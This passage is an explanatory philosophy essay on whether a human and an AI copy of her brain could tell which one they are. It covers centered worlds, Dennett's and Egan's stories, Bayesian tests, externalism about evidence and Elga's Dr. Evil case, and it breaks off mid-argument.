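# Am I the Human or the AI? Reasoning When the Two Cannot Be Told Apart

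## How could someone be unable to tell whether they are the human or the AI?

Self-locating uncertainty is uncertainty about who, where or when one is. A hiker who has a good map but cannot find her own position on it has a mild case. A stranger case would arise if engineers could copy a human mind into a computer. The human and the copy might then have the same memories and experiences, and each might wonder which of the two it was. Nobody can make such a copy today, but philosophers, novelists and physicists have discussed these cases for decades, partly because they help distinguish ignorance of what the world is like from ignorance of one's own place in it, which people rarely separate in ordinary life.

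In the scan case, a laboratory scans a volunteer's brain while she sleeps, and overnight its engineers use the scan to build an AI copy, a computer program that reasons as she does and, we assume for the sake of argument, has experiences as she does. At the moment she wakes in the laboratory's guest room, the engineers start the program and give it simulated input that matches hers, including the light on the ceiling and the stiffness in her neck. Both remember agreeing to the plan the evening before. Each thinks that one of them is lying in a bed and the other is running on a machine, and each wonders which one she is.

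Credence is degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The volunteer may have a credence of 0.99 that the engineers carried out the plan, and the copy will have the same credence on the same grounds. It is much harder to say what credence either should have in "I am the human". The two are subjectively indistinguishable, which means that their experiences and apparent memories match, so neither can tell from the inside which it is. The memories are called "apparent" because the copy seems to remember signing a consent form but never signed one.

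Learning more facts about the world may not help someone tell which one they are. David Lewis published an example of this in 1979, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) examines at length. Two gods know everything there is to know about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is.

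Philosophers who follow Lewis describe this kind of ignorance using centers. A center is a particular person at a particular time in a possible world. Once the plan has gone ahead, the scan case has one world, one time (seven o'clock) and two centers, the volunteer's and the copy's. "The engineers started one program" is true at both centers, but "I am the human" is true only at the volunteer's. A full list of facts about the world therefore rules out neither center, unless a person can match one of the facts to something in their own experience. For example, if the volunteer had a cut on her thumb that the engineers forgot to simulate, anyone in the scan case who learned this could look at their own thumb and know which of the two they were. The puzzle requires a setting where neither of them can find such a mismatch, which is why examples of this kind tend to be so odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia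 of Philosophy acknowledges that it is reasonable to worry about basing a theory on intuitions about them.

John Perry, the other main figure in this debate, did without centers. On his account, people believe ordinary facts about the world, and they come to believe them through inner states. The volunteer and the copy are in the same state when both think "I am the human", but she believes something true about herself and the copy believes something false about itself. The choice between the two accounts makes little difference in the scan case, since Lewis and Perry agree that a person can lack this sort of knowledge, but centers make it easier to divide credence among several candidates. Perry's example of a bear attack shows why the missing knowledge matters. Two hikers agree that a bear is attacking John. John curls into a ball, and his companion runs for help. They have the same picture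 of the world but act differently because each knows which hiker he is.

Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, illustrates the contrast between the two kinds of question with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan him after death and run him as a simulation. The patient asks whether he will really wake up in the simulation. His doctor replies that there is a human being here now and there will be a computer running a simulation later, and that is all there is to know. Müller agrees with the patient that a question remains, but grants that no outside observer could test an answer. If the company simulated a thousand customers and asked each simulated person whether they had just woken from their deathbed, all of them would say yes, whether the customers had survived or had died and left behind replicas with false memories.

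The patient asks before the scan what to expect. In the scan case, the question comes afterwards, when two subjects already exist, and the doctor's dismissal is much less convincing. If an engineer told the copy in the simulated room "you are the program", the copy would learn something about itself.

### A switch and a jewel

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Where Am I?* (1978) is an early version of the puzzle, written as a comic story. The narrator, also called Dennett, must recover a radioactive warhead from under Tulsa. The radiation harms only brain tissue, so surgeons first remove his brain, put it in a vat in Houston, and connect it to his body by radio. He names the brain Yorick. The mission destroys the body, and about a year later he wakes in a new one and goes back to look at the vat. On a whim, he flicks the switch that cuts off Yorick's output. Flicking it had once made him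 collapse, but this time it has no effect.

The technicians explain that before the mission they built a computer duplicate of the narrator's brain, named Hubert, which matched the brain's information processing and its speed. They sent the body's signals to both the brain and Hubert, and for weeks the two produced identical outputs. A master switch, with positions B (for brain) and H (for Hubert), determines which of them controls the body, and it has been set to H. The narrator flips it back and forth, even in the middle of a sentence, and notices only the click. Later he carries a remote control whose two positions have no labels, so after each flip he cannot tell whether the brain or the program is controlling his body. He dismisses this as one of those "philosophical truths of underwhelming significance".

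Then, in front of an audience, the narrator flips the switch again, and someone else begins to speak through his mouth. This speaker says that Yorick and Hubert drifted slightly out of step two weeks earlier. The difference grew, and one of them has since been stuck in a body that the other controlled. The two now know that they are two, and each knows whether he is the one in control. Yet the new speaker admits that he doesn't know whether he is Yorick or Hubert, and neither does the narrator.

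The drift has a different result in Greg Egan's science-fiction story *Learning to Be Me* (1990). Nearly everyone in its world has a small computer in the skull, called the jewel, which receives the same sensory input as the brain. A device called the teacher compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and rebuilds the jewel slightly whenever they differ. Around thirty, most people have surgeons give the jewel control of the body and, after comparing the two for a week, discard the brain.

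As a boy, the narrator hears a friend ask the others whether they are the jewel or the real human. They all answer indignantly that they are the human. But if the teacher was working properly, every jewel was wrongly thinking the same answer. At fourteen, the narrator sees part of the problem. "I am the human" must be true when spoken aloud, because only the brain can move the mouth, but someone who only thinks the words can't be sure they are true.

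Two months before his own operation, at twenty-eight, he tries to order some apples and watches his finger press the key for the next item instead. His body carries on with its Sunday and he cannot stop it. He first thinks that the jewel has taken over while he, the brain, looks on. He then realises that a takeover would require surgical robots to cut and splice millions of nerve fibres, and no robots have yet entered his skull. Until they do, the brain controls the body and the jewel can only receive signals. Since he cannot control the body, he must be the jewel, and he must never have controlled it. For twenty-eight years he felt that he was making choices, but he was a program whose thoughts were constantly corrected by the teacher, which has now broken down.

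Both stories contain a mind trapped in a body it does not control. Egan's narrator can use this experience to work out what he is, because he knows how the brain and the jewel are wired. Dennett's second speaker cannot, because the switch is unlabelled and he doesn't know whether the brain is in control. An experience can help someone work out which of two candidates they are only if they know which one would have it.

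### What the puzzle takes for granted

Someone could be unable to tell whether they are the human or the AI only if a program can have experiences. If no program can, the machine contains nobody who could be mistaken, and whoever truly wonders is the human volunteer. Egan's narrator leans this way at sixteen. He argues that living neurons have far more inner structure than the jewel's optical switches, and that nobody knows what their biochemistry contributes to consciousness. He later turns out to be the jewel. Whether a person could still use her own consciousness as proof that she is the human is a separate question.

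The copy must also be close enough to the original that neither party notices a difference during the period in question, which may be only a few minutes after waking. It does not have to be perfect. In Egan's story, the teacher samples only certain critical neurons, and a girlfriend points out that a discrepancy of one in a billion can hardly matter to people who lose thousands of neurons every day. Matching behaviour is only indirect evidence of a close copy. Dennett's narrator says that weeks of identical output encouraged the engineers but did not prove that they had duplicated the way his brain works.

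Both parties must know that a copy exists, or at least take the possibility seriously. Hubert ran in parallel with Yorick for months, but the narrator had never heard of Hubert and so had no reason to ask which he was. In the scan case, both parties know through memory, because the copy inherits whatever the volunteer knew when she fell asleep. If news of the copy comes later, it has to reach both of them, as it does in the philosopher Adam Elga's case of Dr. Evil, who receives a message about a duplicate of himself.

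The puzzle as usually posed also makes a less obvious assumption, that two matching streams of experience belong to two subjects. That seems the more natural view when one subject is in a bed and the other in a machine, but it could be wrong. Egan's narrator decides at fourteen that the jewel question is misguided, because as long as brain and jewel think in step there is just one consciousness with a spare part. If he is right, "which one am I?" has no answer at seven o'clock in the scan case and gets one only when the two streams begin to differ.

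The most developed doubt about copying comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) treats it as an unsolved scientific question whether physics allows anyone to scan, copy and predict a human brain without destroying it. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no procedure can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. A scanner could still copy a brain by ignoring the quantum details if thought depends only on coarser things, such as which neurons fire. Aaronson explores the possibility that the details do matter. Brain chemistry might amplify tiny quantum events into differences in what a person does, and some of those events might trace back to "freebits", his term for quantum information left over from the early universe that nobody could predict even in terms of probabilities. He is sceptical of this picture himself,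 and claims only that it is sensible and that experiments could refute it.

If part of a brain cannot be copied, the effect on the scan case depends on what that part contributes. If it affects only later choices, the copy can still wake with the volunteer's apparent memories in a matching room, and the puzzle remains for as long as their experiences match. If it shapes the waking experience itself, the copy's morning will differ from the volunteer's, but the copy may not notice because it has only its own morning to go on. The puzzle would disappear only if experience itself required an uncopyable physical basis, which is a bolder hypothesis. The program would then have no experiences, and the only center would be the volunteer's. Even so, she would have to know that the hypothesis was true before she could take comfort from it, and she could not learn this by examining how her morning feels.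 Uncopyability is therefore a serious reason to doubt that anyone will ever face the question, but a much weaker reason to think that a person who seems to face it has already answered it.

### Two neighbouring questions

Aaronson distinguishes simulating a particular brain from simulating something brain-like that could pass the Turing test. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell them apart.

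Machines now sometimes pass the Turing test. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party version in Finnish, expecting ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle with the language. Each of 36 participants questioned another participant and the model, saw both answers side by side, and gave a final verdict on which was human after at least three rounds. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen final verdicts were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which is about what guessing would produce. Judges who relied on style, often treating colloquial Finnish as a human trait, were wrong more often than right. However, the sample is small enough that judges could still be moderately better than chance.

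Other tests have produced different results. The test in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) also had no time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for the human. Results also depend heavily on the model's instructions. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes an American test in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had given it a detailed persona to play, and 36 per cent of the time when they had not.

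None of these results bears directly on the scan case, because a different person is in doubt. A Turing judge knows that she is human and is unsure about someone else. The machine need not have any experiences to fool her, and Dolan notes that the American researchers warn against reading a pass as a sign of consciousness. In the scan case, an outsider may have no difficulty telling the two apart, since an engineer who walks down the hall can see who is in the bed and who is on the server. The two subjects are unsure about themselves, and each can observe only one side of the comparison.

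People also confuse "which one am I?" with the question of whether the copy is the same person as the volunteer who went to sleep. Dennett's narrator raises this second question when he imagines Yorick and Hubert in separate bodies. Yorick could claim to be the true Dennett because he came first. Hubert could make the same claim if he had been running the body for years. The answer might decide which of them kept the marriage and the professor's salary.

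Settling whether a copy is the same person as the original would not tell either subject in the scan case which one it is. If a copy is always a new person, each subject can reason that, if it is the program, it came into existence this morning and its childhood happened to someone else. But it is still just as unsure whether it is the program. If the human and the copy are equally the person who fell asleep, each can conclude that it is that person, but it still doesn't know whether it is in the bed or on the server.

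## What can be checked, and what does a check show?

If both subjects know that the engineers forgot to copy the cut on the thumb, each can tell which one she is by looking at her thumb. Most checks would be less decisive. A subject might find something that is more probable for a human than for an AI copy but possible for both, and how far it should change her mind depends on how much more probable it is for a human.

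A difference between two subjects can't help them work out which one they are if they have no idea which of them it belongs to, as with Dennett's unlabelled switch, but a suspicion can be enough. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) imagines an experiment that produces two identical copies of a person and gives one blue hair and the other green. Exactly one of the dyes makes the eyes sting. The copy who wakes with sore eyes knows that the other copy's eyes are fine, but she has no idea which dye stings, so she learns nothing about her own hair colour. If she had already suspected the blue dye, with a credence of 0.8, sore eyes would have been four times as probable with blue hair as with green, and so would have been evidence that her hair was blue.

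### A test in the guest room

A subject's odds of being the human are her credence that she is the human divided by her credence that she is an AI copy. Odds of 1 are even, and odds of 4 correspond to a credence of 0.8. The likelihood ratio of an observation is the probability of making it if she is the human, divided by the probability of making it if she is an AI copy. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences, then takes a simple form:

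odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. Her new credence that she is the human equals her prior (her credence before she accounted for the observation) times the probability of the observation if she is the human, divided by the overall probability of the observation. Her new credence that she is an AI copy has the same form. When she divides the first credence by the second, the overall probability cancels, leaving the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

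Suppose each subject in the scan case spins around ten times and then stops. People nearly always feel that the room is still turning, because fluid in the inner ear keeps moving for a while. The engineers tried to reproduce this in the simulated body, with little success. A subject passes the test by feeling dizzy. A human passes with probability 0.99, and an AI copy with probability 0.2. Both subjects know these figures from the briefing the evening before.

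The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.99/0.2, or 4.95. A subject who started at even odds and then felt dizzy should have odds of 4.95 that she is the human, which is a credence of 4.95/5.95, or about 0.83. If the engineers had started nine copies and her initial credence had been 0.1, her prior odds would have been 1/9. Passing would raise them to 0.55, a credence of about 0.35, so she would still probably not be the human, despite strong evidence that she was.

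Failing is much more informative than passing when a human fails a test once in a hundred attempts and an AI copy fails it 80 times. The likelihood ratio for a failure is 1/80, so a subject who started at even odds should lower her credence that she is human to about 0.012. A test that both pass with a probability of 0.99 has a likelihood ratio of 1 and changes nothing. A subject who pinches her arm and feels it hurt can easily overlook this, because she has found what a human would find, but a copy would find the same thing if the engineers simulated pinches properly.

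Counting gives the same answers. If the laboratory ran the one-copy version 1,000 times, about 990 of the 1,000 humans and about 200 of the 1,000 copies would pass. Humans would make up 990 of the 1,190 who passed, or 83 per cent. If it ran the nine-copy version 100 times, about 99 humans and 180 copies would pass, so humans would make up 35 per cent of the 279 who passed. The result is the same if the nine copies share their software and always pass or fail together, because all nine would then pass in about 20 of the 100 runs, which is still 180 passes.

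Both starting credences also came from counting subjects. Schneider and Olum (2013) do the same in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, where someone who knows that a computer will copy her brain overnight should wake with odds of 1:1 that she is the simulation, or 100:1 if there are 100 simulations. Bayes' rule doesn't require starting credences to be set by counting. A subject with some reason to start with a higher credence in being the human would multiply her odds by the same 4.95.

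The subjects may also be unsure how good the simulation is. They may think the engineers are equally likely to have fixed the dizziness problem overnight, so that every copy passes, or to have made it worse, so that none does. The probability that a copy passes is then 0.5, and the likelihood ratio of a pass falls to about 2. A subject learns little from a check without some knowledge of how the copy was likely to go wrong, and one who has no idea what the engineers left out can't make up for this by running more checks of the same kind.

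Weatherson's *Are You a Sim?* (2003) points out that two observations can be informative together even if each is useless alone. Suppose the lamp in the guest room comes on red or green at random, and a chime sounds high when the lamp is red and low when it is green. In the simulated room, a programming error has reversed the pairing. Red light and a high chime are each equally probable in both rooms, but only the human can get both together. So if a subject checks the features of her morning one at a time and finds that none favours either answer, she has not shown that the whole morning is uninformative.

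Likelihood ratios sometimes contradict first impressions. Thomas (2021) argues in *Simulation Expectation* that finding a secret laboratory full of simulated worlds need not make us more confident that our own world is simulated, though many people would suppose it should. Imagine that the people of one unsimulated world run 100 simulated worlds, and that each of these runs another 100, which run none. The unsimulated world certainly contains simulations, but only 100 of the 10,100 simulated worlds do, so finding some favours being unsimulated by about 100 to 1. If the worlds have equal populations, someone who set their initial probability of being unsimulated by counting people would raise it from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. Thomas cautions that people might find only a room of humming computers that appear to be running simulations, and it is unclear whether that is more probable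 in a simulated world or an unsimulated one.

### "I am conscious, so I am not a program"

A subject can't avoid tests by reflecting that she is conscious if the copy also has experiences, as the scan case assumes. The copy can reflect in the same way and be just as right, so being conscious has a likelihood ratio of 1. To infer from her consciousness that she is not a program, she would need to know that no program can be conscious. She can't learn this from her own experience, which shows at most that one being has experiences, whatever that being is made of. If she gives the premise some credence without being sure of it, she is in effect unsure how many candidates there are, which makes the calculation harder.

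Dretske, in *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?*, raises a difficulty even for the part of the argument that looks safe. A zombie resembles a human but is not conscious of anything. Dretske does not doubt that his readers know they are not zombies, but he asks how they know. Someone who looks into the fridge and sees a bottle of beer is aware of the bottle, but the bottle would be the same if nobody were aware of it, so nothing about it indicates that anyone sees it. The position of one's limbs does not indicate awareness either, because a zombie's limbs also have positions.

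Dretske argues that you can't prove you are conscious by pointing to a pain, even if pains exist only when someone is aware of them. He compares pains to what he calls crocks. A crock is a rock that you see. There could be no crocks if you were a zombie, but you can't use one to prove that you are conscious, because it looks exactly like a rock and you can't tell that it is a crock unless you already know that you are seeing it. He thinks that pain is similar. Without the awareness, what remains of a pain is a bodily condition such as an injury, which he calls protopain and which a zombie could have. To know that you have a pain and not just a protopain, you must already know that you are aware of it.

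Dretske agrees that we know by introspection that we are not zombies, but he thinks the word only labels our way of knowing and does not explain it. He says that he has experiences of beer bottles but no experiences of those experiences. Some philosophers at a conference suggested to him that if zombies have no beliefs, anyone who believes she is not a zombie must be right, and that such a reliable belief counts as knowledge. Dretske replies that this fails for zombies that have beliefs but no sensations. He also doubts that a belief is knowledge merely because it cannot be false. If life depended on some undiscovered physical condition, anyone who believed that the condition held would be right, since the dead believe nothing, but that alone would not make her belief knowledge.

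Other philosophers find this too demanding. David Chalmers, whom Dretske criticises, holds that having a conscious experience is enough to justify believing that one has it. This view seems more attractive, but if it is right, each subject in the scan case still knows only that it is conscious, not which one it is. If Dretske's question has no good answer, neither subject knows even that it is conscious. An external test for consciousness would not separate them either. Floridi's *Consciousness, Agents and the Knowledge Game* proposes a game meant to distinguish conscious humans from zombies and robots by which versions of it they can win. If the copy is conscious and reasons as the volunteer does, it should win the same versions.

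An engineer listening to both subjects could learn little from the words "I am conscious," even if no program had experiences. The copy reasons as the volunteer does and remembers, or seems to remember, a lifetime of talking about her feelings, so it would say the same words in the same tone of voice whether or not it had experiences.

### An argument from meaning

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a brain that had always lived in a vat could not truthfully say "I am a brain in a vat". On his view, what a word refers to depends partly on what its users have dealt with. The brain has dealt only with the vats in its simulated surroundings, so its word "vat" refers to those, and it isn't inside one of them. Schneider and Olum consider a version of this argument about simulations. If I am a computer simulation, then by "computer simulation" I mean something that runs on the simulated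 computers in my world, and I am not one of those. If I am not a simulation, the sentence "I am a computer simulation" is plainly false. The sentence is false either way, so I can conclude that I am not a simulation.

Schneider and Olum give two replies. They first grant the theory of meaning. The human and the simulation then wonder about different things when they use the same words, but only because their surroundings differ, and neither can inspect those surroundings. Each still cannot tell which of them it is. Schneider and Olum then question whether the theory applies to the phrase "I am a computer simulation". "Computer" expresses a mathematical idea, which Turing made precise, and a simulated person could have the same idea as anybody else. In that case the human and the simulation mean the same thing by the phrase, and it is true when the simulation says it.

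The scan case provides a simpler reply to Putnam's argument. Schneider and Olum suggest that when a computer copies a living person's brain, the copy's words refer, at least at first, to whatever they referred to when that person used them. The volunteer learned the word "computer" from real computers, so the copy's word refers to real computers too. At seven in the morning, the copy can say "I am running on the server down the hall" and be right. Putnam's argument might begin to apply if the copy spent decades among simulated objects and its words gradually changed their reference. Even then, the copy could remember that morning's question and ask how it should have answered.

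The argument would also fail as a check, because the copy can follow the same steps as the volunteer and reach the same conclusion, "So I am not a simulation". A subject who knows this learns nothing about whether she is the volunteer or the copy by reaching that conclusion.

### Does the human have better evidence?

An internalist about evidence holds that a person's evidence depends only on what goes on in her mind, such as how things look and feel to her. On this view, the volunteer and the copy have the same evidence because their experiences match. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues assume something like this in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* when they suppose that duplicating a brain's states duplicates its evidence. An externalist holds that evidence can include facts about a person's surroundings. The volunteer sees a real ceiling, while the copy only seems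 to see one. If "I see a ceiling" is part of the volunteer's evidence, then she has better evidence than the copy, and that evidence rules out her being the copy.

Weatherson used this idea against the simulation argument. Bostrom (2003) argued in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* that at least one of three things is true: humanity is very likely to die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations hardly ever simulate their own history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. The argument depends on the principle that if you know what fraction of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and have no other relevant information, your credence that you are simulated should equal that fraction.

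Weatherson first shows that the principle needs careful limits. Suppose that more than 90 per cent of people are simulated, and that a woman spent last night listening to bootleg recordings, watching baseball, drinking beer and stubbing her toe in a distinctive way. Weatherson calls someone a "suman" if they are either a human who had such an evening or a simulated person who did not. Almost nobody else has had such an evening, so nearly all simulated people are sumans, and sumans make up more than 85 per cent of the population. The woman doesn't know whether she is simulated or whether she is a suman, so the principle seems to require a credence above 0.9 that she is simulated and above 0.85 that she is a suman. These add up to more than 1.75, so her credence that she is both must be above 0.75. But anyone who is both is a simulated person who did not have such an evening. The principle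 would therefore require her to be fairly confident that she did not have an evening she knows she had.

The obvious response is that she should use her evidence about her evening. Weatherson's challenge is to explain why that evidence should bear so strongly on whether she is a suman and not at all on whether she is simulated. The scan case largely avoids this problem. Both candidates seem to remember the same evening, so if we define "suman" by what people seem to remember, the only suman is the human. The fraction of candidates who are sumans is then one half, the same as the fraction who are human, and the principle gives consistent answers.

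The evidence might still favour being human. Weatherson allows that the principle might be right about the credences people should have before they get any evidence. To reach a conclusion about their present credences, Bostrom also needs the premise that none of their evidence makes it more or less probable that they are simulated. Weatherson gives two ways to deny this premise. Externalists could say that seeing a dagger provides different evidence from having a simulated experience of a simulated dagger. Some internalists could follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in taking evidence to be the stimulation of our sense organs. A simulated person has at most simulated eyes, so she would lack the evidence that a human gets through her eyes. Weatherson claims only that nobody has given a good reason to rule these views out. He concludes that it is permissible to be very confident of being human,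 even for someone who knows that most people like her are simulated.

The probability that the copy has "I see a ceiling" as evidence is 0, so the volunteer's likelihood ratio is infinite and she should be certain that she is the human. The copy's evidence is only that it seems to see a ceiling, which is equally probable for both, so the copy should stay at even odds. The two should therefore have very different credences, although neither can tell from the inside which credence she should have.

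An externalist can accept this. Weatherson, following Timothy Williamson, thinks that people do not always know what their evidence is, and that a simulated person may fail to realise that her evidence differs from theirs. Similarly, a sleeper may be unable to tell that she is dreaming, but few people conclude that nobody ever knows they are awake. The reply is reasonable for ordinary life but much less convincing in the scan case, where the volunteer has just learned that someone else is having the same experience and is wrong about the ceiling.

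Thomas prefers an externalist view of evidence, but thinks that even on this view we may have to conclude that we are probably simulated. He sets aside Weatherson's example of eyes because Chalmers and Bostrom have argued that people in a rich enough simulation have real eyes made of computation. He instead uses the example that the universe is more than ten billion years old and mostly lifeless, which we ordinarily think we know. If most simulated worlds only look that way, this knowledge would be strong evidence that our world is not simulated.

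Thomas offers three tentative answers. First, we could give up externalism and count only the appearance of a vast, lifeless universe as evidence. Second, we could keep externalism but deny that we know what the universe is like. Bostrom suggested this in a reply to Weatherson, arguing that where illusions are everywhere, people can't trust appearances, so even the few whose experiences are accurate don't gain knowledge from them. Thomas extends the suggestion to people who don't know how many simulations there are but whose general evidence about appearances makes it probable that they are in one. He admits that he has no compelling argument for it. Third, we could grant that an unsimulated person's evidence supports her being unsimulated, but hold that she can reasonably be less confident than that evidence allows, because she is in a bad position to tell that she has it.

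The suggestion about knowledge works better in the scan case than in the case it was made for, because the volunteer knows the engineers' plan, whereas nobody knows how many simulated people there are. With one copy, half of the subjects who seem to see that ceiling are mistaken, and a source that misleads half of the people who rely on it does not normally provide knowledge. If the volunteer's evidence is what she knows, it then includes only that she seems to see a ceiling, which is also true of the copy. This argument does not affect the Quinean view, which Thomas leaves aside, since light strikes the volunteer's eyes whether or not she knows it. A drawback of that view is that "light is striking my eyes" is part of her evidence even when she has a serious reason to doubt it.

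The defence of simulated eyes works less well for the copy. If the copy's words keep the reference they had for the volunteer, then "I have eyes" is false when the copy says it this morning. Keeping that reference lets the copy ask a meaningful question, but it also makes many of the copy's ordinary beliefs false. An externalist argument has to start from this difference between the copy's beliefs and the volunteer's.

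Weatherson also complains that Bostrom confuses two claims. Even if we have no reason to think our evidence more probable for humans than for simulated people, it does not follow that we have a reason to think it equally probable for both. This is a fair criticism of an argument about the whole population of the universe. In the scan case, however, the subjects do have a reason to think the probabilities equal, at least about how things seem, because they both know that the engineers set out to make the two mornings match.

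The volunteer and the copy know this only if they can trust their apparent memories of the briefing. In *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, Birch (2012) accuses Bostrom of selective scepticism, since the simulation argument relies on our having good evidence about the physical limits of computation. The volunteer and the copy are selective too, but they have a better excuse, since the copy's inherited memories of the plan are true. A subject who also doubted the briefing would have no particular reason to wonder whether she was the copy.

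### Near-matches

So far the two mornings have matched exactly. Real engineering would produce small errors, some too small for anyone to notice. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, describes a case in which such errors add up. Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* defends the principle that subjectively indistinguishable people in the same world deserve equal credence, and the case is one of Weatherson's several objections to it. Dr. Evil makes 999 duplicates of a student named Dakota and puts the thousand Dakotas in numbered cells. The colour of the cells changes gradually from green at cell 0 to blue at 250, red at 500, yellow at 750 and then back to green. Nobody can tell two neighbouring cells apart by eye.

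A Dakota who sees green walls should give equal credence to being in cell 0 and cell 1, since she can't tell those apart. She should also give equal credence to cells 1 and 2, and so on around the circle. If she does this at every step, she must think she is as likely to be in the red cell as in a green one, while looking at a green wall. This problem arises because equal credence carries over from one pair to the next even though indistinguishability does not.

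Weatherson thinks Elga has two good ways to avoid the absurd result. He could follow Delia Graff Fara, who denies that different colours are ever really indistinguishable. Or he could say that two situations match only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same situations. Cells 0 and 1 then fail to match, because a person could tell some other cell in the circle from one of them but not from the other. But on this definition, a rule of equal credence for matching people doesn't apply to two Dakotas who can't tell their cells apart.

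Three states are enough to cause the difficulty. Suppose the volunteer's neck is stiff to degree S1, and the necks of two AI copies feel slightly stiffer, the first to degree S2 and the second to degree S3. Nobody can tell S1 from S2, or S2 from S3, but anyone can tell S1 from S3. Dogramaci and colleagues use three states related in this way to argue against one rule for updating self-locating credences, and they find it natural to think that the person in each state has different evidence. The volunteer's evidence leaves open S1 and S2, the first copy's leaves open all three, and the second copy's leaves open S2 and S3.

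If each of them divides credence equally among the remaining candidates, the volunteer has a credence of 1/2 in being the human, the first copy has 1/3, and the second copy has 0. They disagree because the set of remaining candidates depends on who is asking.

The volunteer can't always tell which set is hers. If she could always tell that her evidence excluded S3, and the first copy could always tell that its evidence did not, each could distinguish S1 from S2 after all. So she may have evidence that rules out a candidate without knowing that she has it. Externalists would already say this about the ceiling, but here it applies to how a neck feels, which an internalist would count as evidence. A subject in this position may be unsure both which candidate she is and how many candidates she should consider.

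## Does having no evidence either way justify equal credence?

The calculations for the dizziness test started each subject in the one-copy scan case at even odds. That starting point needs a justification, but Bayes' rule can't provide one, and neither can anything a subject notices when the two mornings match.

The traditional defence is the principle of indifference, under which you should give several possibilities equal credence if you have no evidence favouring any of them over the others. But the result depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Adlam's *Questioning Self-Location* illustrates this with a die. The probability of rolling a one is 1/6 if the possibilities are the six faces, but 1/2 if they are "one" and "not one". Philosophers call this difficulty Bertrand's paradox. People would reject the two-way division for a die only because they know something about how dice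 roll. Someone with no evidence at all would have no grounds for preferring either division.

The scan case raises the same problem if the engineers start nine copies. A subject who divides credence equally between "I am the human" and "I am a program" gives 1/2 to being the human, while one who divides it equally among the ten candidates gives 1/10.

### A narrower principle

Elga's principle of equal credence covers far fewer cases, because it applies only to centers he calls similar, meaning that they are in the same world and subjectively indistinguishable. The philosopher David Builes calls a close variant "center indifference", a name that helps distinguish it from the older principle.

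The restriction to centers settles how to divide the possibilities, because each center belongs to a completely specified world and no further facts remain by which to divide it. At seven o'clock, the nine-copy version of the scan case has ten similar centers. "I am a program" is true at nine of them, so it no longer gets the same credence as "I am the human".

Without the restriction to one world, you would also have to give equal credence to the ordinary world and a possible world where a brain in a vat has your experiences but almost all its beliefs are false. Elga thinks that would be ridiculous, so he allows a bias against ordinary sceptical hypotheses but not against self-locating ones. One world can be simpler or more plausible than another, but the volunteer and the copy live in the same world, so neither can claim to live in the more plausible one.

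A real subject is also unsure about countless other things, which causes a technical problem. Weatherson imagines a physicist who doesn't know the exact half-life of a new element. It could take any of infinitely many values, so she gives zero credence to each, and therefore to each fully specified world. All her centers then have equal credence, zero, even if she is certain for no reason about which one she is. Weatherson suggests comparing broader claims instead, such as "I am the human" and "I am the copy". These should get equal credence if every world that contains one of the two subjects also contains the other, with matching experiences. He suspects Elga ought to accept this.

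### Dr. Evil's dilemma

Dr. Evil, safe in a battlestation on the moon, is planning to destroy the Earth when he receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages. Its members have built a replica of the battlestation in their laboratory and put a duplicate of Dr. Evil, called Dup, inside. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, and Dup is reading the same letter. They will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't.

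Dr. Evil could ignore the letter if he were sure that he was Dr. Evil, since the Force can't reach him on the moon and he doesn't care what happens to a duplicate. Elga argues that he can't be sure. Dr. Evil remembers growing up as Dr. Evil, but he now knows that two people seem to remember this and that one of them is wrong. He can still trust the memories as a record of Dr. Evil's childhood, but not as evidence that the childhood was his own.

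Elga compares him to O'Leary, who spends the night in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at one, he remembers no earlier waking, but he shouldn't conclude that it is one o'clock, because he would remember none at two either.

If Dr. Evil's credence in being Dup is one half, he should surrender to avoid the risk of torture. Elga accepts this but is not entirely comfortable with it. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state that matched his own and each facing torture if it surrendered. The Defense Force could have responded with thousands of brains of its own. Elga dislikes the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race".

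The appeal to memory shows at most that Dr. Evil should be unsure who he is. He could be unsure and still have a credence of 0.9 that he is Dr. Evil. Elga needs another argument to get from uncertainty to equal credence.

### The coin and the coma

While a man named Al sleeps, researchers make a duplicate of him in duplicate surroundings. In the morning, the two wake in subjectively indistinguishable states. Al knows the plan in advance, as he does in every later version of the story. His position is like the volunteer's, except that his duplicate need not be a program. What the duplicate is made of doesn't affect the argument, which depends on the two having matching experiences.

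Elga then adds a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it during the night and make the duplicate whatever the result. Let *p* be the credence Al should have, on waking, that he is Al. Elga wants to show that *p* must be 1/2, and he begins with assumptions that few people would dispute:

- Al's credences are precise numbers that obey the rules of probability.
- An extra coin toss that affects nothing should not change *p*, so whatever holds in the version with the coin also holds in the version without it.
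- Al's credence in heads should be 0.1 when he wakes, because he knew the chance and has learned nothing about the result.
- The coin is independent of which one he is. If he found out that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 0.1.

Together, these give Al's credence in each of the four possibilities:

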